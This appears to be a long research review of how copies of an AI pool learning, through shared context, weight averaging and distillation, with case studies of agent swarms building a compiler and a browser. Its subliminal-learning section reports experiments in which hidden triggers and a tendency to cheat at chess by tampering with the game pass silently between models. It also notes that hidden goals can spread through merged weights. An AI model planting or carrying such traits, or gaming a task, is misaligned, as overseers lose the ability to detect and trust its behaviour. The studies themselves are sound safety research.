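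Judging by the agents' logs, long sessions seem to stall because agents try less and give up too early. Before their first reset, the teams' typical edits on the rectangle task shrank from about 150 lines to 30, and their reasoning from about 28,000 tokens per attempt to 7,000. Single agents on the processor task ended 532 of their 763 turns without proposing anything, and those turns used two thirds of the money. In nearly all of them, the agent had declared that no further improvement was possible. One agent declared 1,710 cycles the practical limit but later got down to 1,644, and a team that forgot reached 1,077.

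Another agent kept having ideas but stopped testing them. It worked out a new way of selecting values but rejected it because of a mistaken estimate. Even after correcting the estimate in a later turn, it declined to try the idea because it looked complex and risky. The shared weights could evidently produce the idea, so the agent's context was holding the agent back.

One team's last improvements before a reset had saved only a few cycles each, bringing its program to 1,201 cycles. The reset let a new agent try a much larger change. Its first version was worse, at 1,409 cycles, and its second only matched the earlier result. The agent then borrowed a small trick from a teammate's program and reached 1,136 cycles.

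Like the recruits in March's simulation, the restarted copies have not absorbed the group's past, including its long list of failures. Reports of failure can save repeated work, as the theory predicts, yet Tan and colleagues got better results by deleting everything except the best program. A good program already contains most of what worked, and a list of failures may discourage an agent from trying a related idea that would succeed. Because they deleted all the failure reports, a short list of well-tested failures might do better still.

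### How much to take from the others

A copy's context is limited, so whatever it reads from its teammates leaves less room for its own work. In *AgentFugue*, Hu, Qian and colleagues (2026) use a separate language model to condense what the copies share. When a copy has filled a set amount of context, this model writes a short note on what the copy established, tried and ruled out. The note replaces the full record in the copy's context and goes into a shared hub. Another copy that finds the note relevant can query the hub, which answers from the full record.

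In one experiment, teams of one, two, three, five and eight copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model from Alibaba, attempted 100 questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires long web searches to find a short fact. The average copy's accuracy rose steeply at first and levelled off at about five copies. As the team grew, the copies replaced their own searches with each other's results. Each copy made fewer searches and opened fewer pages, while use of the shared hub rose several times over.

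Hu and colleagues attribute the levelling off to a limit on how much useful material one copy can absorb. Another likely reason is that copies search in similar ways, so the sixth finds less that is new to the other five. Agents in teams of different models used the hub several times as much, and a smaller mixed team was as likely as the largest team of copies to have at least one member find the answer. But some of those models were much stronger than Qwen, so the result does not separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using stronger ones.

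Even with two agents, the hub did better than having a central agent divide up the work. On 200 BrowseComp questions, pairs of Qwen copies with the hub answered 50.0% correctly, compared with about 45% for pairs directed by a central agent and 36.0% for a single copy. But the hub's model had special training in writing useful notes, and those notes also tidy up each copy's own context, so some of the gain may not come from sharing.

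A copy that writes a note has to guess what others will need later. *Ask on Demand* (2026) instead lets a copy ask for information when it needs it. The copy states what it is missing, what it already knows and what decision depends on the answer. A small model then approves or rejects the request. If it approves, a text search picks the teammate with the most relevant records, and the copy gets an answer that quotes those records. The small model was trained on paired trials, in which the same team continued from the same moment once with the request approved and once with it denied.

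The experiments measured how sharing changed which items the agents used. For each pair of agents, diversity is the share of the items used by either agent that only one of them used. If two agents each look at four products and two of these are the same, they have seen six products between them. Only one agent saw each of the other four, so their diversity is 4/6, or about 67%. Team coverage in this study is the number of different items the whole team used, not a chance of success.

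On AppWorld, where agents complete errands across several simulated apps, teams of three whose members asked each other questions when they needed to had the highest average diversity of all the methods, and covered about as much as independent agents. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, these teams had slightly less diversity than independent agents but looked at more products in total. So copies can overlap more and still see more in total, perhaps because asking a teammate saves effort that they can use to look elsewhere. Both results suggest that exchanging findings does not always narrow a group's search.

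With Qwen3.5-35B, the share of AppWorld tasks completed rose from 53.9% for independent agents to 62.8%, and the success rate on WebShop rose from 42.5% to 45.5%. Sharing summaries at regular intervals helped much less, reaching 54.7% on AppWorld and 42.7% on WebShop. The copies were poor judges of when asking would help, and when all their requests went through without a filter, AppWorld completion fell to 56.7% and token use rose.

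*Ask on Demand* also reports how often at least one agent in a team succeeded and how often the team's submitted result, taken from its most confident member, was correct. With nine agents on AppWorld, communication hardly increased the chance that at least one would succeed, from 88.3% of tasks to 89.2%. But the submitted result was correct on 55.8% of tasks without communication and 62.5% with it. For a team of that size, as in the debates, recognising which copy has succeeded is harder than finding a solution.

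### Training copies to work as a swarm

All these teams used models that had not been trained to work with copies of themselves. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained models to do so. Each agent in their swarms decides when to work alone, when to send a message and when to read one. If any agent reaches the right answer, the whole team is rewarded, but the reward shrinks by up to a quarter as the team uses more tokens. Eight teams attempt each problem independently, and training makes the behaviour of the more successful teams more likely. The training changes the weights before the work begins, and they stay fixed while the swarm explores.

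In one task, four copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, each receive a private number, and at least one of them has to submit all four in order. Adding copies makes the task harder because each copy needs more numbers from the others. If each number reaches a given copy correctly 95% of the time, that copy gets all three numbers it needs 86% of the time in a group of four, but all fifteen only 46% of the time in a group of sixteen. The trained swarms, tested with eight agents, solved more than 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative, so the alternative must have solved fewer than 4% of them.

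The other task is closer to the scenario. Copies of the slightly larger Qwen3-1.7B look for the exit from a tree of rooms with three doors at each junction. Every copy sees the doors in the same order, so copies with the same habits explore the same branches. A complete search can take 780 moves, which usually exceeds a single copy's budget, but copies can tell each other which branches they have claimed or exhausted. With equal budgets for training and search, communication reduced repeated exploration by nearly half, and the swarms beat independent copies by up to 9.4 percentage points.

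When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own success, cooperation broke down even though the agents had identical weights, so a team reward was essential. The tasks are artificial and the models tiny, but the results suggest that the performance of today's teams, which aren't trained to work together, may understate how well copies could divide up a search.

### Robots, and parallel practice before deeper practice

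*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the picture of one mind with many bodies. A coding agent with fixed weights writes a program to control a robot, watches what happens, and revises the program. Once the agent has used up its practice attempts, the finished program runs without it on new scenes. In one comparison, which used simulated robots, several agents practised making toast at the same time, each in its own environment, and shared their files.

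| Coding agent | Number of agents | Practice attempts in total | Hours | Success on new scenes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 1 | 32 | 14.2 | 40.6% | 66.4 |
| Codex | 2 | 32 | 9.2 | 56.3% | 65.6 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 1 | 48 | 13.7 | 50.0% | 63.3 |
| Claude Code | 4 | 32 | 4.9 | 87.5% | 92.2 |

A single Claude agent took 13.7 hours, while four finished in 4.9 hours with fewer practice attempts, and their program scored 92.2 rather than 63.3. The table has one row for each arrangement, and Huang and colleagues do not state how many times they ran each one. Results in this kind of work can vary widely. On another simulated task in the same study, a program developed in 8 practice attempts always succeeded, while one developed in 16 succeeded only 55% of the time. The two Codex agents also saved time but did not raise the score. The time saving is therefore more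 convincing than the higher score, although total effort rose from 13.7 to 19.6 agent-hours.

Parallel practice may be most useful early on. In *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), agents prepare for tasks in unfamiliar software by setting themselves exercises and recording what they learn in a shared memory. First they work on up to four exercises at once, and after each round a planning agent reviews the results and picks new exercises to fill the gaps. Then they practise one exercise at a time, each harder than the last and chosen based on what they learned from the previous one.

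Agents averaged 74.5% on four test tasks after both phases, 65.5% after the parallel phase alone and 56.5% after the sequential phase alone. On two of the tasks, agents that had only practised in sequence did worse than agents with no practice. Four tasks are very few, but running the parallel phase first makes sense, because copies can map a program's main features separately, whereas an exercise that tests the limits of a rule has to wait until one of them has found the rule.

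### What separates the successes from the plateaus

A shared finding has to be right, or at least easy to check, because an error in it can spread to other copies. In RSIAgent, some agents practised filling in forms and recorded a rule in memory that a marker for missing data was an acceptable answer. A checking agent approved the rule, so it stayed there. Later attempts followed it without looking for the missing facts, whereas the same mistake by an independent copy would have spoiled only that copy's form.

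Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that teams gain most on tasks that divide into separate parts, and that the gain shrinks as the model gets better at doing the task alone. The games and the packing problem do not divide this way, but teams still gained on them because each agent could build on the previous one's result and could confirm from the score that the result was good.

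In Tan and colleagues' experiments, however, teams had exact scores and still stalled until resets cleared their memory. Park and colleagues' team kept shrinking its digit recogniser for days without any planned resets. The two studies used different models and tasks. Park and colleagues also told each agent to start with a different approach and keep its own variation, and their agents explained their findings in messages, whereas Tan and colleagues' agents saw only programs and scores. Any of these differences could explain the contrasting results. An experiment that added resets to Park and colleagues' teams, or rules against convergence to Tan and colleagues', would help show which differences matter.

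Tan and colleagues suggest that communication makes agents' proposals more alike as soon as they read each other's solutions, while the benefit of building on improvements accumulates over a long run. This would explain why teams often lose to a strong single agent when the budget is small, and it fits the early lead of the independent copies in Park and colleagues' games. It also implies that, for the benefit to last, a team needs new variety from different assignments, fresh contexts or new observations.

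None of these experiments shows how the balance changes in a large collective. The biggest team of capable agents had nine members, and Jha and colleagues tested their tiny models in swarms of up to sixteen. Park and colleagues found that the advantage of sharing grew from three copies to five, but they warn that returns may diminish with more copies, as they did in AgentFugue.

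## Experiments in which copies pool their learning in the weights

A copy's context can hold only a limited amount of what its teammates write, but a lesson trained into the weights takes up no space in the context. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, bases his case for digital minds on this kind of sharing.

### Bits sent and knowledge gained

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says that digital copies can share what they learn through their weights because they run exactly the same network on different machines. Thousands of copies can each study a different dataset and then average the weight changes they compute. What a brain-like machine has learned depends on the quirks of its own hardware, so a younger machine can't take over its connections and has to learn by imitating it, which is slow.

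Hinton estimates that a spoken sentence carries about 100 bits, according to notes on one of his lectures published as *Hinton*. He says in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. That is equivalent to about ten billion sentences. He told the BBC, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google and warns us all*, that it is as if there were 10,000 people and "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it".

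The size of a message is a poor guide to how much the receiver learns from it, though. Suppose a copy of Llama 3 70B trains on a transcript of 100,000 tokens from its own work. An update to all its weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, or 1.1 trillion bits, while the transcript takes up about 4 million. The other copies have the same starting weights, so any of them could calculate the same update from the transcript, apart from random choices in the training procedure. In information theory's terms, the update therefore contains at most about 4 million bits of new information. About 280,000 copies would have to pool entirely different transcripts of this length to fill an update of that size.

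The update is still useful, because the other copies don't have to repeat the training. In that theory's terms, it makes the information more usable without adding to it. But the figure of a trillion bits is a measure of the network's size, and would be the same however little the copy had learned.

The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár raises a different objection, that Hinton's argument holds only if networks learn as much from each experience as brains do. Suppose a network needs a thousand experiences to learn what a person learns from one. Ten thousand copies that share perfectly would then learn about as much in a day as ten people who could share perfectly, which is only ten times what one person learns.

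Hinton does argue that networks learn well. In an interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, quoted in Digital Scholarship, he points out that the biggest chatbots know far more than a person does, with about a trillion connections to the human brain's 100 trillion. This compares knowledge per connection, whereas Huszár's objection is about knowledge per experience, and chatbots have read vastly more text than any person. Sharing can make up for slow learning only where experience is plentiful. If only forty people in the world have a certain disease, copies in ten thousand hospitals will still have at most forty patients to learn from.

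### Averaging turns many copies into one learner

To train a network, software shows it an example, measures its error, and calculates how each weight should change to reduce that error slightly. Researchers call the resulting list of numbers the gradient, and the set of examples behind one change to the weights a batch. Suppose each of *N* copies averages the gradient over *b* examples of its own, and the collective then averages over the copies. If *g*ᵢⱼ is the gradient from copy *i*'s example *j*, the result is

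(1/*N*) Σᵢ [(1/*b*) Σⱼ *g*ᵢⱼ] = (1/(*Nb*)) Σᵢ Σⱼ *g*ᵢⱼ.

The right-hand side is what a single learner would get from a batch of *Nb* examples. Copies that average at every step are therefore mathematically the same as one learner with a batch *N* times as large. They all start each step with the same weights, so "one mind with many bodies" describes them exactly. The number of copies that are useful depends on how large a batch a single learner can use.

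*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains why there is a limit. The gradient from one example points partly in the direction that would help on all examples and partly in a direction peculiar to that example. Averaging the gradients over a batch of *B* examples makes the peculiar parts cancel, and their variance falls in proportion to 1/*B*. Once they have mostly cancelled, two different batches give almost the same gradient, so the learner gains little from having both.

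If *B*crit is the critical batch size, *S*min the fewest steps in which any batch could reach a given level of performance, and *E*min the fewest examples, their model gives

steps = *S*min (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

examples = *E*min (1 + *B*/*B*crit).

| Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 *B*crit | 11 *S*min | 1.1 *E*min |
| *B*crit | 2 *S*min | 2 *E*min |
| 10 *B*crit | 1.1 *S*min | 11 *E*min |
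| 100 *B*crit | 1.01 *S*min | 101 *E*min |

Below the critical size, doubling the number of copies nearly halves the training time and adds little computation. Growing the collective from *B*crit to ten times *B*crit only reduces the training time to 55% and takes 5.5 times as much computation. Another tenfold increase shortens the remaining time by only 8%.

McCandlish and colleagues proposed estimating *B*crit from the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. This estimate predicted the largest useful batch to within roughly a factor of ten on eight kinds of task. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, object that the derivation assumes a simpler training method than developers use for language models. They measured the limit directly on OLMo,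 a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. From a saved point in training, they started several branches with different batch sizes, trained each on 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. The noise scale underestimated the limit by several orders of magnitude.

With this method, the critical batch started near zero, grew quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. If working copies learned in the same way and each contributed 100,000 tokens to every update, about 170 copies, far fewer than Hinton's 10,000, could contribute before the extra data began to go to waste.

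The 170 is only an illustration, because the limit varies widely. When McCandlish and colleagues wrote, developers were training image recognition on batches of thousands or tens of thousands of examples, while OpenAI's agent for the computer game Dota 2 used batches of more than a million moments of play. McCandlish and colleagues expect higher limits in complicated games, where each example is a noisier guide because chance affects the results and it is hard to tell which action earned a reward. Copies in very different jobs would probably have varied gradients too, which would make more of them useful. The limit can even depend on how researchers score the network. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), a study of networks that predict what users will do next, puts *B*crit at about 570 for overall prediction error, but at only a third of that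 for measures that reward getting the top few recommendations in the right order.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also treats the noise scale as a rough guide and notes that the useful limit depends on the workload, the training method and the target quality. The limit also changes during training. Merrill and colleagues started with small batches and doubled them as the critical batch size grew, which let them train the smaller OLMo model in 43% fewer steps with a slightly better result. A collective should likewise learn from few copies at first, since most of the gradients from a large fleet would duplicate each other.

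### Fleets that feed one network

Robots can also pool their experience in the weights, rather than in shared files as the robot agents that practised making toast did. In 2016, Sergey Levine and colleagues at Google had between 6 and 14 robot arms make more than 800,000 attempts to grasp objects over two months, and trained one network on all the attempts. A single arm working at the same rate would have needed between one year and a little over two to make as many.

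OpenAI's Dota agent used the same arrangement in simulation, with tens of thousands of games running in parallel. In both cases, the bodies only collected experience. A central process did the learning and sent out new weights, so nobody had to merge networks that had learned separately. However, the experience has to reach the central process, and every body has to run the same network even if a different one would suit its circumstances better. Google's arms differed slightly in their hardware and camera positions, but one network could handle those differences. It might be harder for one network to control a fleet that worked in both kitchens and coal mines.

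Yunhao Ge, Laurent Itti and colleagues (2023) built a decentralised collective. According to USC Viterbi, 102 agents each learned one image recognition task, such as telling apart car models, flower species or diseases on chest X-rays. They then shared what they had learned over a network until every agent could do all 102 tasks. This cut the time needed by a factor of 101.5 compared with one agent learning the tasks one after another, counting the time spent communicating and combining knowledge.

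The saving is nearly perfect because the tasks are separate. All the agents have the same large, fixed network, and each trains only a small module for its own task. When an agent receives another's module, it gains a skill without changing anything its other skills rely on. This avoids the limit on batch size that applies when many copies learn one thing together.

The method saves time but not much work, since the agents between them still have to train once on every task. It also gives each agent a set of separate skills, which the agent may not be able to connect. For instance, an agent that held the facts about London and New York time in separate modules might still not notice the bug. Itti believes the approach can grow to thousands or millions of tasks, and Ge describes image recognition as a starting point.

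### When copies diverge before merging

Copies that average at every step have to stay in constant contact. In Sutton's example, a copy goes to the other side of the planet to learn something, and its weights would change for days or weeks before it reported back. Averaging them with the original's weights would then no longer be the same as learning from both sets of experiences.

A network with two weights shows why. It multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, and both weights start at 1. Two copies each learn to multiply by 4, one by raising *a* to 4 and the other by raising *b* to 4. Averaging their weights gives *a* = *b* = 2.5, so the merged network multiplies by 6.25. If the copies had learned to multiply by 1.1 instead, the merged network would multiply by 1.05 × 1.05 = 1.1025, which is almost right. Merging works much better when the copies' weights have changed only slightly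 from a common starting point.

In large networks too, averaging several versions of one pretrained model often works well if their extra training was short and similar, whereas averaging networks that began from different random weights usually produces one that performs very badly. Copies of one AI are therefore easiest to merge at the start, and gradually become harder to merge as they learn.

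Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. Suppose a thousand copies of a network each learn a different fact, and learning it raises that copy's response to a question about the fact from 0 to the correct value, 1. If the changes don't affect each other, averaging them leaves each response at 0.001, while adding them gives the correct value. But if each change also raises the response to every other question by 0.01, an effect machine learning researchers call interference, adding the changes gives a response of about 11, and averaging them still gives only about 0.01.

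Repeated training fixes both problems, because each new step measures the remaining error and corrects it. But the collective then has to go over the examples from all thousand jobs repeatedly, which is much more work than the single exchange Hinton describes. The central "hive mind model" in Patel's version of the scenario would avoid averaging, since it learns from its agents by distillation. It would still need enough of each agent's output to learn from, and would have to learn the new lessons without losing the old ones.

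Losing the old ones is a serious risk. A network that trains on one task and then another often loses the first, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training assumes that all the examples are available from the start and represent everything the network will face, as Soltoggio and colleagues explain. They list three kinds of remedy:

- Replay mixes examples from old tasks into the new training.
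- Regularisation discourages changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks.
- Parameter isolation gives each task weights of its own, as in the collective of 102 agents.

All of these take extra memory or computation. Researchers in federated learning meet the same problem when users in different places have different data, and some now let the network adapt to each user or region. For copies of an AI, this would mean pooling general lessons in their shared weights and keeping local ones, such as how one lab prepares its slides, in a small adapter or in text. But the collective would need to know which lessons are general, and Soltoggio and colleagues say that measuring the similarity between tasks is still an emerging field.

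### How far learning on the job has come

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview, Sutton complains that a large language model stops learning when people start using it. The interviewer suggests that assistants do learn, by storing memories about their users and picking things up within a conversation. Sutton replies that their weights never change. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a method they call continual backprop. They hope to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

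These hopes come from two people who are building a company, and Patel and Sutskever thought in late 2025 that human-level learning on the job was at least five years away. Even if forgetting can be solved in one agent, two agents that have learned separately may still be unable to merge. In the interview, Sutton predicted an approach that doesn't require merging. As in Shulman's superorganism, each new agent would start as a copy of one that has already learned, which would save the huge cost of training it from the internet.

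Learning during use also makes testing harder. Developers normally test a model after training and before release, but Soltoggio and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps learning needs testing for as long as it is in use, on old tasks as well as new ones. If ten thousand copies pool their learning every night, the model in use each day differs slightly from the one tested the day before.

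### Absorbing more than the lesson

Sutton told Patel that corruption would become a big issue for any AI that tries to absorb what its copies have learned. If the original read in everything a copy had learned about Indonesia, for example, the new material could contain viruses or hidden goals, he said, and could "warp you and change you". He asked how cybersecurity would work for minds that split up and recombine.

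When he said this, researchers had already found a version of the problem. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a language model can pick up a trait from unrelated training data, which they called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers from its output, then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the sequences. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often. The trait did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has different weights. Copies of one AI start from the same weights, so they meet the condition for transfer.

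*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by roughly the same amount in the same direction, whatever the teacher is writing about. This shift, called a steering vector, makes cats more likely in answers about animals and also slightly changes which digits the teacher writes. The student has to imitate those digits, and because it has the same network, it can do so easily by learning the same shift. The shift is then still present when the student talks about animals. In a different network, the shift that produces those digits would have a different meaning or none.

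To test this, Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers but left the instruction in place. The student hardly picked up the trait. When they produced the shift directly, without any instruction, the student did pick it up. They could also predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and for those four the shift had no effect on the model's stated preferences in the first place.

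Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether skills, hidden triggers and cheating could pass in the same way as a fondness for cats, which is harmless and can be produced with a simple instruction. They used Qwen models and removed any mention of the trait being tested from the training data.

| Trait | What the student trained on | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
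|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a small random network (variance explained) | Word lists and answers to general questions | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.27 for a simple linear formula |
| Counting letters (correct answers) | Answers to general questions | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | Number sequences | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% for male names |
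| Trying to cheat at chess | Number sequences | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The last two rows come closest to what Sutton feared. In the third experiment, the student behaves normally until it sees a female name, so someone who tested it with other prompts would notice nothing. In the fourth, the student saw only numbers from a teacher that cheated, and it then won 43.2% of its games against a chess program it could beat only by tampering with the game.

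Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible, and do not claim that it is common in real training. In most of them, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for 32 candidate tokens at each position, which hold more information than the tokens the teacher wrote. A student given only the written tokens learned the format of the random-network task but could not predict the outputs at all. The trigger for French did transfer through written tokens, but this took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate never rose above 17.0%. A collective that distils its own copies would have access to all the probabilities, so this limitation may not protect it.

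They also confirmed that a shared base model matters. Nemotron, a model from a different family, scored 9.8% before training on the letter-counting teacher's answers and 9.5% after. It was able to learn the skill, since it reached 80.9% when they taught it to count letters directly. Transfer within one model is still the most consistent, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions newer work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

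A more important limit is that transfer depends on how the student trains. All the experiments on open models described here used LoRA, a common method that adds a small correction to the network's large tables of weights. The correction's rank is the number of independent patterns of change it can combine. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was strongest at a medium rank. A Qwen model that mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training did so in 50.4% after training at rank 32, but in only 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues likewise found it only with low-rank training.

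Transfer also depended on the standard instructions at the start of each conversation. The student that scored 50.4% was trained and tested with the same opening sentence, which said that it is Qwen. Without that sentence, it mentioned wolves only 12.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

This is reassuring about a collective that occasionally retrains its whole network, but less so about one that exchanges adapters, which are often LoRA and take much less data to send. An operator would also probably give all its copies the same opening instructions, and Nief and colleagues saw the strongest effects under that condition. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

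Copies with frozen weights that only read each other's messages avoid subliminal learning, because it happens in training. They can still believe a false report, but an operator can find the report and delete it. Merging weights directly can pass on traits without subliminal learning, because whatever a copy has picked up is already in the weights it sends. If one copy in a thousand has acquired a hidden goal, averaging will dilute it along with that copy's useful lessons. Averaging doesn't protect against a tendency that most of the copies have acquired from their work, for instance because cheating earned a reward in many of their jobs.

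An operator could try to inspect what a copy has learned before absorbing it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify subliminally learned traits from the student's LoRA update alone, by comparing it with directions in the original network that correspond to particular words. This would suit a collective whose copies send in adapters. A trait that no single word describes, such as a trigger, may be harder to find. The operator might also need to look for more than the teacher's own trait, because in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studied 30 favourite colours, students sometimes picked up a related colour more strongly than the one their teacher preferred.

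## Observation of large groups of agents at work

By 2026, companies and researchers were running groups of agents far larger than those in the controlled experiments, on real software and open research problems. These cases show what happens when hundreds or thousands of agents work on the same task. They are weaker evidence about the value of sharing, because hardly anyone compared the group with a single agent, or with isolated agents, given the same computing power. Most of the figures also come from the systems' developers.

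### Sixteen copies write a compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. His experiment is the closest of these cases to the scenario because all the agents had the same weights.

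The copies shared a store of code, but they had no leader and could not send each other messages. Before starting a task, a copy claimed it by creating a text file with the task's name. If two copies claimed the same task, the software that managed the code rejected the second claim, and the copy that made it had to choose another task. When a copy finished, it merged its changes with those of the other copies, and a new session began with an empty context. The copy in the new session had to learn what had been done so far from the code and from progress notes, which often listed failed approaches.

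Carlini let the copies choose their own tasks, and they usually chose the next most obvious one. Identical copies probably find the same task obvious, so the claims kept them from duplicating work, much as the random seeds did in Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's simulations. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each copy could work on a different test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each copy tried to get it to compile a different open-source program.

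Then the copies tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. This was one large task, and all 16 hit the same bug. Each fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 copies didn't help.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler he knew to be reliable. A test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault had to be in the selected files, and the copy could narrow it down by moving some of those files back to GCC.

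Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets 20 of them wrong. If each copy tests a random 50 files, its selection includes at least one bad file nearly two thirds of the time, and it can find that file by halving the selection about six times. Two copies' selections share a bad file only about 5% of the time, so the copies mostly fix different bugs. Some bugs remained even after every file worked in these tests, because certain pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the copies needed another method to find those pairs.

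The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The copies wrote 100,000 lines of code for a compiler that can build a working version of Linux for three types of processor. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

The compiler still has serious weaknesses. It relies on GCC for one early stage of booting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and it produces less efficient programs than GCC does even with GCC's optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such problems, but new features and fixes often broke working features. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. If so, adding more copies would not have helped much.

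Carlini's way of dividing the kernel also required a program, GCC, that already compiled it correctly. A team writing something new has no equivalent, so splitting one large failure into many small ones may be much harder.

### Equal peers and planners

Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, also began with agents of equal status. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) explains why this failed. The agents coordinated through a shared file that listed who was doing what, and only the one agent holding the file's lock could change it. Agents often held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them got about as much done as two or three would have.

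A lock can have this effect because only one agent can hold it at a time. If each agent needs the lock for a fraction *f* of the time it takes to do a task, the group can't finish tasks faster than 1/*f* agents that don't have to wait. A limit of two or three agents corresponds to an *f* of between a half and a third. Adding agents beyond that limit only makes the queue for the lock longer.

Cursor then removed the lock. An agent could read the file at any time, but its changes failed if another agent had altered the file in the meantime. This was more reliable, but the agents now avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for a whole feature, and the group kept busy for long periods without making progress.

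The third design worked much better. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start further planners for particular areas. Each worker carried out one task without coordinating with the others. After each cycle, another agent judged whether the work should continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked all the work and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it held up the workers, who could resolve conflicts themselves.

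Carlini's copies were also equals, so hierarchy isn't always necessary. His method of claiming tasks may have worked better because each task had its own file, so a copy holding one task did not block the others. His copies could also work out what to do next from a long list of failing tests. Cursor's agents used different models and had a less clearly divided job, and either difference could have mattered too.

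Cursor tested the third design by having it write a web browser, later called FastRender, from scratch. Lin said in an interview (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, roughly 300 on each machine. Each machine worked on one area, such as the rules that control a page's appearance. Most changes did not conflict, because the planners divided the work into parts that rarely overlapped.

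The agents could check their work against the official web standards, which were included in the code, and compare screenshots with correct ones. The programming language they used also catches many mistakes automatically. Knowing about each other's work also affected what the agents did. Lin believes one agent brought in an existing JavaScript engine because it knew others were still writing their own. This let it continue without waiting or duplicating their work, and it planned to replace the borrowed engine later.

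Long runs still needed regular fresh starts, which Lin says counteract drift and tunnel vision. Carlini's copies also started each task with an empty context. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system whose agents import each other's conclusions before every cycle of work. The system can also delete its accumulated memory at intervals while keeping the best program. These designs are consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that resets can restart a stalled team, but they don't independently measure the effect, because other parts of the systems also differed.

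### What outsiders found in the browser

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build it and got 34 errors. The programmer also checked the last 100 commits, or saved sets of changes, and found none that compiled cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Cursor had published a screenshot and a video but no working version for others to try. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, had claimed only that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*).

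A week later, Lin demonstrated the browser to Willison. It was slow but usable when loading Wikipedia, CNN and a page on GitHub with JavaScript turned off. Lin said Cursor had allowed the agents to introduce small errors because requiring every commit to compile would have made them wait for each other. He said the agents usually fixed these errors within a few commits, and the number of errors stayed stable.

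Both accounts could be right. Suppose one commit in five introduces an error, and each error is present in 30 commits before an agent fixes it. The code then contains six errors on average. A commit compiles only if neither it nor any of the 29 before it introduced an error, which happens about once in 800 commits. A large group can therefore fix every error quickly and still almost never have a working program, unless it stops adding features long enough to fix the remaining errors.

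In February, Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* described the agents' output as "almost entirely runnable" and said that Cursor had never intended the browser for outside use. The same month, Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for ease of maintenance, in the bottom 5% of systems the company sees. It also found that parts of the program depended heavily on each other. The company used its own commercial tool, but the low rating suggests that planners can keep agents from colliding without producing a well-organised program.

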